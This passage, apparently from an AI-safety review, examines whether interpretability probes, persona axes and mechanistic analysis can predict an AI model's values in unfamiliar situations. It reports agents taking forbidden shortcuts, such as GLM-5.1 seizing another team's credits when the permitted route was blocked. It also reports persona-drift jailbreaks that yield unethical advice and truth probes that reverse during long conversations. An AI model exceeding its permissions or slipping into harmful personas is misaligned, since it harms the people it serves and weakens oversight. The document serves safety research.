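The largest model declined fastest according to both probes and slowest according to its own answers. Each model supplies its own perplexities, so distances may not be comparable across models, and this could make the 70B model's decline look steeper than it is. But it can't explain why the two kinds of measurement differ. Haller and colleagues left the 1B model out of this comparison because its AUC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. A value-robustness curve can also look flat because it starts near its floor.

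The AUC was higher for exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly than for the full set, but it fell at least as fast. With the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for the full set. A high AUC near training is therefore little reason to expect a slow decline farther out.

#### What the decline doesn't explain

The decline here was in a representation of truth, not in a value. An assistant that can tell a refund is due may still lie about it. It could also keep a value while losing the knowledge needed to act on it.

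A fitted slope also doesn't show why the line falls. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial resemblance to their training text, but random typos may also damage the name that makes a statement true. Both explanations fit the falling line, but they predict different results for correctly spelled statements in an unusual style. Such statements should cause little trouble if damaged names are the main cause, but correct spelling won't help if the cause is unfamiliar style.

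Perplexity also fails the equal-distance test. For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple facts, translation and negation both left average perplexity almost unchanged, but translation clearly lowered the AUC of the non-linear probe while negation had no effect on it. To check that perplexity reflects distance from training, the researchers compared it with how often six-token sequences from the statements appear in the public training data of OLMo, another model. The correlation was −0.69, which is strong but leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

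### Comparing datasets, features and difficulty

Testers can compare two whole collections of texts rather than score one text at a time. MAUVE, for example, groups texts with similar internal representations and compares how common each group is in the two collections. Its score ranges from near 0, when the collections hardly overlap, to near 1, when they are nearly identical.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied MAUVE to real user requests to OpenAI's models. They trained one model on requests that matched the test requests and another on requests from a different period, user group or place. Another AI model then judged which gave the better answers. Random samples of the same data had an average MAUVE score of 0.96. Requests from later months and from other user groups had similar scores, 0.54 and 0.61,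 but the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons after the shift in time and 87% after the shift in users. After a shift in place, which had a much lower score of 0.05, it lost 88%.

This comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the two models in the time comparisons had trained on data from many of the same months, which probably made them more alike. Still, perplexity did no better. By that measure, the other user groups were slightly closer to the training data than random samples were.

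Measures like MAUVE also need a sample of the situations in question, and nobody has a representative sample of the situations a superhuman AI would face. Rare events also barely affect these measures. If one email in a thousand offers the assistant a bribe, the result is nearly the same as if none did.

Counting changed features is easier to interpret. Testers list what differs from training, such as the customer's language, the sum involved and whether anyone reads the logs, and add up the differences. The weakness is that each difference counts equally. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features independently in 11 simulated workplaces, where 23 language models had opportunities to do things that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. From over 600,000 runs they estimated a model of the form

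log odds of misbehavior = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one feature. A conflict between the AI's goals and those of the humans had one of the largest effects. Changing the name of the tag around the model's written reasoning had almost none.

Weighting each feature by its effect would help, but the weights may not carry over to other models. Extra irrelevant material in the simulated workplace increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and barely changed it in Google's. Järviniemi and colleagues also adjusted their workplaces until some misbehavior appeared, so the weights may differ in ordinary use.

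Task difficulty is another possible measure, since target situations will often involve harder tasks. Testers may be able to estimate it without grading answers. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports that internal representations are more spread out on questions a model gets right, and that this pattern held on three datasets very different from the original ones. In an 8B model, average spread fell from 0.089 in groups of questions with all answers correct to 0.076 in groups with 30% correct.

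But equally difficult tasks can differ in robustness. In the exam set that Haller and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B answered 86% of questions correctly in both sociology and world history, but the truth slope was −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for history, perhaps partly because the history questions were about ten times as long. Difficulty has a more basic weakness as a measure for values, because it mainly predicts failures of competence, and falsely telling a customer that no refund is due takes no more skill than saying so truthfully.

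### Same words, different options

Suppose an assistant's instructions are 400 tokens long and include the sentence "A payment above $500 always needs the owner's approval." The owner then changes "always" to "never". If "never" is 100 times less probable than "always" in that position and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of the instructions is multiplied by exp(ln 100/400) ≈ 1.012, so a perplexity of 12 becomes 12.14. The edit changes one feature and makes sending a payment no harder, but it lets the assistant empty the bank account without the owner's approval.

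*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports experiments in which the options changed while the task and the rules stayed the same. In one, an AI agent had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing down a company's cloud services. It could cut back the services and ask for more money, but it wasn't allowed to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In a second version, the permitted tools were still available but could no longer solve the problem. GLM-5.1 then took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

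Across seven tasks and ten models, blocking the permitted route raised forbidden or related shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical left the rate unchanged. Each version differed from the original in one feature, so a simple count of features badly fails the equal-distance test. Even when the shortcut was allowed, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it would not help with the task.

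However, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the study's 86 shortcuts, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the effect of blocking the route is specific to how these tasks work. Labeling a task critical also differs from giving an agent a critical task. Even so, an axis that doesn't account for the available options would miss the largest effect they found.

An axis based on stakes needs a precise definition, because studies use the word for different things. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) grades scenarios as low, medium or high stakes by the harm that misconduct could cause, from small fines to deaths, so higher stakes are a reason to follow the rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, the stakes were the importance of completing the task, so higher stakes are a temptation to break the rules. Stakes and options can also change together. *Why Agents Compromise Safety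 Under Pressure* (2026) describes situations in which an agent's workable options shrink as the consequences of failure grow. A curve plotted against stakes alone could then show a decline in robustness caused by the loss of options.

The options available to a system are probably more relevant to its values than wording is, but they are hard to put on a numerical scale. Testers would have to list what the system can do, what each action would achieve and who could stop it. They can do this for a shop's bank account, but they may not be able to do it for a system that finds options no human has thought of.

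### Allowing for what the axis leaves out

Even a careful measure will omit something. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into an observed part, which a model's numerical representation of the text captures, and an unobserved part. The unobserved part may be outside the text, such as who wrote it, or in the text but missing from the representation.

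The usual correction deals only with the observed part. Suppose large sums are at stake in 10% of the tested situations but in 50% of those the assistant will meet. If the assistant lies in 20% of large-sum cases and 4% of the rest, its average failure rate in the tests is 5.6%. Testers can weight each large-sum case by 5 (0.5/0.1) and each other case by 0.56 (0.5/0.9), which gives an adjusted rate of 12%. This rate is right only if nothing else relevant has changed.

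Lin and colleagues add a margin for whatever else might have changed:

worst-case rate = adjusted rate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The last two terms come from the data. σ is the typical error in predicting failures from the observed features, about 0.22 in this example. ν, about 1.67 here, grows as the tested and future situations look less alike. The other three terms describe the omitted features, and we have to assume their values. C_Y reflects how much of the prediction error those features would explain, and C_D reflects how much more the weights would vary if they took those features into account. ρ reflects how far the omitted features that affect failure are also the ones that have shifted. The worst-case rate is about 16% if the product of these three terms is 0.1, and about 31% if it is 0.5.

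Lin and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4.1 with competition math problems and two altered sets, one with different surface details, such as the numbers, and the other with different underlying logic. The usual correction was too optimistic for both, and more so when the logic changed. When the researchers used simpler language models to measure the change in logic, most of the models showed almost no difference between the original and altered problems. Testers who rely on a weak model to measure distance could therefore judge a fundamental change to be very close to the training data.

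The assumed terms are the difficult part. Testers can hide a known feature, measure how much worse the estimate gets, and use that to judge how much unknown features might matter. But the result may not carry over from one shift to another. When Lin and colleagues trained models to do well in the worst case, the best value for the product was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, and assuming too large a value made the models worse.

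The method also requires every kind of future situation to have some chance of appearing among the tested ones. If no assistant has been tested while managing a thousand companies by methods no accountant can follow, there is no result to reweight, and the formula gives no limit on how often the assistant would lie in that situation.

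## Checking that internal representations keep their meaning

Researchers have no test scores for untested situations, so they might instead track a representation of honesty inside the assistant. They would find it in familiar situations, such as refund emails, and then test whether the same pattern of activity keeps its meaning in more distant ones. In the earlier toy example, honest replies averaged 10 along the direction (3, −2) and lies averaged −3. Suppose these averages have swapped by the time the assistant has run the shop for a month. The probe's readings would look just as clear as before, but lies would now average 10 and honest replies −3.

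Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered dataset. Their method shows whether information about truth is still present after a shift. This check reuses the old probe, because nobody will have labeled examples from the target situations to train a new one.

### Truth directions that reverse in conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by telling "yes" from "no". They showed Gemma each question with both answers, recorded its activity as it processed the answer, and trained a linear probe on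 90% of the questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They used the other 10% to help choose the best layer.

They summarized the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the incorrect one. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. Because the margin is a sum, a few large positive terms can hide several questions that have reversed.

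The researchers then placed a short script before the questions, in which a user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gives two absurd replies, one placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After the announcement, the probe separated correct and incorrect answers much less clearly. After the two replies, the margin was negative, meaning the separation had reversed. The researchers used the same method to find a direction for ethics from yes/no ethics questions, and it also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

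The direction may have tracked the expected answer rather than the true one. In ordinary conversation these are the same, so a probe trained only on ordinary conversation can't separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new truth probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples. They didn't do the same for ethics, so we don't know whether a more stable ethics direction exists, even though ethics is much closer to what a value-robustness curve measures.

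The improved truth probe still failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly stable for general questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

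| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

This pattern would defeat the safeguard of adding a few questions with known answers to a long job and trusting the probe as long as it scores them correctly. Here the probe would still have scored general science questions correctly while giving wrong scores on the topic that mattered.

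Other results suggest that the reversals depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued in the script about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Explicit fiction had a much weaker effect. The representations hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back but didn't become positive.

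On this account, the direction may always have meant "true according to the character now speaking". That meaning is stable, but it isn't the one a tester wants. If the shop assistant starts playing a hard-nosed trader, the probe might label its bluff to a supplier as true.

The reversals were stronger in larger versions of Gemma 3. The 27B version reversed somewhat more than the 12B version, and the 4B version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long conversation. Methods that need no labels didn't solve the problem. Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions, often did worse than guessing after a long conversation, even on general facts.

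The effect of steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity to push its output one way, can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, which they read just before the model answered. Adding it pushed Gemma toward "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The experiment also doesn't show that the truth directions cause Gemma's answers. Showing that would require causal tests.

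Developers can repair some of these failures once they find them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to detect cyberattack requests in short inputs failed on long ones. They designed new probes that handled long inputs better, but they had labelled long inputs to test on.

### The Assistant Axis

If changing a model's role can reverse a representation, it would help to know which role the model is in. A persona is the character a language model enacts, and its traits shape the model's answers. Chat models normally enact a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of this default persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

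The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, and collected 1,200 answers. An AI judge filtered out answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining answers to get one point per role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the fully played roles.

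Lu and colleagues also calculated the direction along which the roles varied most, without specifying which persona was the assistant. This direction resembled the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Identical directions score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0. Reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the other.

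To see when models drift, the researchers had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the default persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A model's position depends heavily on what the user just said, and familiar requests can bring it back. In one conversation, Qwen agreed to play a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

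The farther a model drifted from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often it gave harmful answers to a later question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance did not determine harm, since a demon persona gave more harmful answers than an angel persona at about the same distance from the assistant. The axis therefore seems to measure distance from familiar behavior better than it represents any particular value.

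Lu and colleagues also limited the drift directly, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activity in one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 to 5 by adding 2v and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, roughly where the average default answer lies. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

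They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful character. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Even so, at least a quarter of the prompts probably still worked. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new tests. None of the models was a frontier model or had been through reasoning training.

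### The same axis in other languages

The extracted axis can differ considerably between languages, even though most people would consider a change of language a fairly small shift. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili 0.886, so sampling noise can't account for most of the difference. An AI model translated the prompts and no human checked them, so translation errors may account for some of it.

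The threshold transferred across languages less well than the direction did. The model's default state lay above the English cap only in English. In the other 30 languages it lay below, and it tended to be farther below in languages with less text on the web. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter the model's ordinary replies in all 30. Yoo and colleagues measured positions but didn't apply the cap in those languages, so their study doesn't show what the altered replies would be like.

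Across nine languages, steering strongly toward the assistant's end of the axis cut the share of replies giving clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and the English axis still worked about as well as each language's own. Steering the other way increased harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more with a language's own axis than with the English one.

So a representation can keep much of its meaning while its scale changes. If a shop owner sets an alarm's threshold using English emails, the alarm could go off at every Swahili email, even if the assistant is equally honest in both languages. According to the persona selection model, language models learn their characters from training text, so differences in that text are a plausible cause of the change in scale, but Yoo and colleagues couldn't examine Qwen's training text.

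### Which internal units to follow

A network may not use the direction that a probe finds, so researchers could track its neurons instead. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces one number for every token. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this number and adds the result to the token's list. The fixed list is part of the model's weights, so it stays the same in every conversation, although later layers may respond to it differently.

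Many researchers stopped using individual neurons to interpret models because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron was active for pictures of cats' faces and the fronts of cars. These researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a large dictionary of "features" and express a model's activity as a sum of a few of them.

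A dictionary depends on its training data. If a pattern of activity appears only in situations missing from those data, training won't push the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually assume a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text, which the reversals in Gemma call into question. A plausible dictionary may not even reflect anything the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and probes can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. These are good reasons to distrust a dictionary far from its training data, but they don't show how quickly it becomes unreliable.

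Researchers have recently moved back toward using neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

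Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure is encouraging, but a neuron could still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

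A description of a neuron may fail in new situations even if the neuron's output is stable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge short descriptions of neurons in one model, and the judge distinguished text that activated those neurons from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting activity from a description is a good test, but random text makes it an easy one. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations, so the choice of text matters.

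Size is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A more capable successor could therefore be much harder to check even if its parts were just as clean.

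A value such as honesty is also unlikely to depend on one neuron. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that, for safety work, neurons steer behavior about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Testers will probably need to follow groups of neurons, and may still need probes to identify which groups to follow.

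### Goals that lie partly outside the system

Better units won't help if what testers are looking for is partly outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure a system's goals, partly because the environment helps determine them. They imagine a mouse that learns to search a maze for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. The mouse is directed toward cheese, but its brain need not represent cheese.

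They also object that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They add that goals can differ in ways that are hard to specify, as do the goals of winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time.

Rajcic and Søgaard support their view with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. But this is weak evidence about value probes, which read the activity of one network as it runs, not the weights of many separately trained networks. They also mention that the type of probe might explain the failure, though they favor the explanation that networks don't encode goals directly.

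The mouse is a better argument, but it also shows why internal evidence is useful. If someone puts a piece of yellow plastic in the maze, an observer who has only watched the mouse reach the cheese can't tell whether it will go for the plastic, but one who knows that the mouse is looking for something yellow can make a good guess. Testers can use internal evidence to predict behavior if they also know which things in the maze are yellow, even though the internal evidence doesn't identify the goal on its own. Extending a curve requires only that prediction, so testers don't have to settle what the mouse really wants.

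Similarly, the shop assistant may represent whether the customer would accept a statement as true. In refund emails this nearly always matches honesty, because customers know what they paid. But if the assistant manages a thousand companies by methods no accountant can follow, its clients may accept almost anything. Testers therefore have to check both that the representation works as before and that what it tracks still matches honesty. They can investigate the second point partly by studying the clients, without examining the network.

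The objection about different internal processes matters less here because the check follows one representation within one system. It becomes serious if the target situations involve a successor model. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that one system may pursue the same goal in several ways, which would contradict the premise that one known mechanism produces the behavior across the tested range.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about specifying goals is the hardest to answer. "Tell the truth" and "tell the truth unless no human could ever find out" lead to the same reply in every test that humans can score. Testers can rule out only the alternative goals they think of and can set up a test for. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study behavior in realistic simulations, but humans have to judge those results too. They accept that measures of goals can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

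### What a pass and a fail look like

Suppose the testers train a probe on refund emails and freeze it. They run the assistant on pairs of replies, one honest and one dishonest, and count how often the probe scores the honest reply higher. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, they train new probes for each situation, both on the assistant and on a copy of its network with random weights. The numbers are invented.

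| Situation | Frozen probe | New probe | New probe on the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund emails | 97% | 97% | 61% |
| Negotiation with suppliers | 94% | 95% | 60% |
| A simulated month in charge | 22% | 93% | 62% |

The last column is a control for the problem that Méloux and colleagues describe. A random network has learned nothing about honesty, so any success with it must come from something simpler, such as the wording of the replies. If the random network had also scored 95%, the results for the real assistant would mean very little.

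The frozen probe passes for negotiation. It clearly fails for the month in charge, where it usually scores the lie above the honest reply, much as Lampinen and colleagues' probe scored false answers about chakras above true ones. The new probe's 93% shows that the network still separates honest replies from dishonest ones, but along a different direction. The frozen probe therefore can't be part of the case for extending the curve, though its failure doesn't show that the assistant has become dishonest.

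To pass convincingly, the frozen probe would have to score high in long conversations, in unusual roles and in other languages, with the same cutoff throughout. The questions would have to concern the subject of the conversation, since the probe can stay reliable on general questions while its results reverse on the relevant ones. Some pairs should also distinguish honesty from whatever the probe is most likely to be detecting instead, for example by making the honest reply the one the owner least wants to read.

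Each of these tests needs someone who can tell which reply is honest. At distance 8, the frozen probe would still produce a score for every report on the thousand companies' accounts, but no accountant could tell whether a high score still meant the report was true.

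## Using known mechanisms to predict behavior on unseen inputs

A frozen probe can pass all its tests even if the assistant doesn't use the information that the probe detects. Anyone extending a curve therefore needs a mechanism that was found in familiar situations and improves predictions about unfamiliar ones.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at Anthropic hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", but noted that their analysis would first have to hold off-distribution. One encouraging sign was that features a sparse autoencoder had learned from text alone also worked on images. But a feature can respond to the right inputs without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

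### A mechanism small enough to write down

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested such predictions directly. They began with tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had already studied. One of these, PriceTag, asks a model whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The correct procedure fits on one line:

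answer = (price > lower bound) AND (price < upper bound).

A high-level causal model is a description of this kind. It specifies a few variables and how each one determines the next. For PriceTag, the intermediate variables are a lower check and an upper check, each true or false. Everything else, including the wording of the question and the currency, counts as background.

A network could answer correctly without following this procedure, so researchers have to find out whether it contains the two checks. They run the model on two prompts, a base and a source. Then they copy the part of the activity that might carry one variable from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish:

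new activity = base activity − S(base activity) + S(source activity).

S selects the part of the activity that carries the variable. If the activity were only two numbers and the variable occupied the first, copying it from the source (1, 3) into the base (4, 1) would give (1, 1). In a real model, the relevant directions rarely line up with single numbers, so Huang and colleagues used a search method to adjust S until the swaps changed the output as the high-level model requires.

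Suppose the question in the base prompt is whether a $7.50 item costs between $5 and $10. The lower and upper checks are both true, so the answer is "yes". In the source prompt, the item costs $12 and the bounds are $4 and $9, so the lower check is true and the upper check is false. If the researchers copy only the upper check into the base run, the answer under the high-level model should be "no", even though the item in the base prompt is still within its bounds. A model that reliably changes its answer in such swaps probably computes something like an upper check.

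In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the lower check appeared in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both in the activity at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. If the lower check failed, the model seemed to answer "no" without using the upper one.

### Counterfactual simulation

Having located the variables in familiar prompts, Huang and colleagues used them to judge answers to unfamiliar ones. They call the method counterfactual simulation.

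Suppose the prices are now in lira, and the prompt asks whether a ₤12 item costs between ₤4 and ₤9. The model wrongly answers yes, but the testers have no answer key. They copy each check from this run into dollar prompts that the model has already answered correctly. These outcomes are invented.

| Variable copied from the lira run | Dollar prompt that receives it | Answer before | Answer after | Value in the lira run |
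|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper check | $7.50, between $5 and $10? | Yes | No | False |
| Lower check | $2, between $5 and $10? | No | Yes | True |

"True AND false" gives "no", but the model said "yes". Its answer therefore didn't come from the known mechanism, and the testers have reason to distrust it. They repeat the swaps with many dollar prompts, because the result of a single swap may depend on some accident of the prompt that receives it:

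score = (swaps that give the required answer) / (all swaps).

The method assumes that a consistently correct model follows a systematic procedure, and that a departure from this procedure indicates an error. Testers can work out the variable's value from the new prompt, but then they must already know the correct value. They can instead infer it from the model's own answer, but then a model that computes the wrong value and acts on it consistently will pass.

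### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues compared this method with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to its own output. The other is a probe they trained on familiar prompts to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored every method by AUC-ROC, which Haller and colleagues also used for truth probes. Here it measures how reliably a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and random guessing scores 0.5.

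Besides PriceTag, there were four tasks:

- Indirect-object identification: in a sentence where Anna and Ben are working and Ben gives a book to someone, name Anna.
- RAVEL: name the country a city is in.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP: follow an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter.

Each task had two shifts that left the correct procedure unchanged but made the model less accurate. These are the results for seven of the ten, with the best of four confidence measures in each case:

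| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese prompt | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
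| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its best result was on indirect-object identification, where the model records whether the repeated name came first or second and then outputs the other name. Replacing common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets barely affected the method's performance, although the model made many more mistakes.

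In the PriceTag results, scores on familiar prompts were a poor guide to which method to trust on new ones. On dollar prompts the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, so a tester would have chosen the probe. But when the currency symbol changed, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. A probe that read the activity at the causal variables also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, so knowing where the mechanism is wasn't enough. Counterfactual simulation, which checks that those variables still have their expected effect, held up better.

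One experiment resembles a robustness curve. Before asking the model about a city, the researchers gave it two example cities from a single country, and they varied the country. The model's accuracy fell from 89% with examples from Vietnam, near the familiar end of the range, to 72% with examples from Suriname. Over the same range, the best confidence measure fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation, which is based on the mechanism, stayed almost level, at 0.932 and 0.931.

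The gain was much less clear on MMLU. On familiar questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Counterfactual simulation scored higher when the researchers added a fifth option claiming that the correct answer was A, but they conclude that causal methods do not outperform confidence on this task. They attribute this to MMLU's range of subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and to their high-level model, which described only the multiple-choice format. Honesty is more like MMLU than PriceTag in this respect, because nobody can state it as a one-line rule.

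A successful swap doesn't guarantee a useful prediction either. In some early layers, swaps changed the output almost exactly as required, but the same variables were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is correct.

The method is attractive for studying values because testers could build it from honest replies alone, without examples of failure, which may be rare. But it needs the unfamiliar prompt, because it copies activity from the model's run on that prompt. It could therefore flag a suspicious report when the assistant writes it, but it couldn't give a failure rate for situations that nobody has yet produced, which is what an extended curve is supposed to do.

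### Predicting a rule from familiar inputs alone

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted this harder task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 very small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

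The rules disagree about this string:

`())(()`

The string `())(()` has three of each symbol, so it is true under the counting rule. Its running balance of opening minus closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The balance falls below zero at the third symbol, which closes a parenthesis that was never opened, so the string is false under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues kept every string on which the two rules disagree out of training.

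The models had one to three layers and differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data and their weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. All of them labeled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, the models fell into clusters. One cluster followed the counting rule, another mostly followed the nesting rule, and a small third cluster followed neither. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model either follows a rule or doesn't. Their results are less clear-cut than that, since only 28 models labeled at least 90% of the 1,000 strings by the nesting rule, only three labeled all of them that way, and the three-layer models varied widely.

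The researchers then looked for signs of the rule in each model's attention heads, using only familiar strings. They measured how strongly each head attended to every earlier symbol when the model reached the end of the string. Some heads attended consistently more, or consistently less, to positions where the balance had gone negative than to other positions. Such a head is tracking violations of the nesting rule, which counting alone does not require.

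This sign was a good predictor. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a violation-tracking head went on to label most of the disputed strings by the nesting rule, though about a third of the models that did so had no such head. A second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the model should move "does" to the front, but a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". A similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model would follow, though less precisely.

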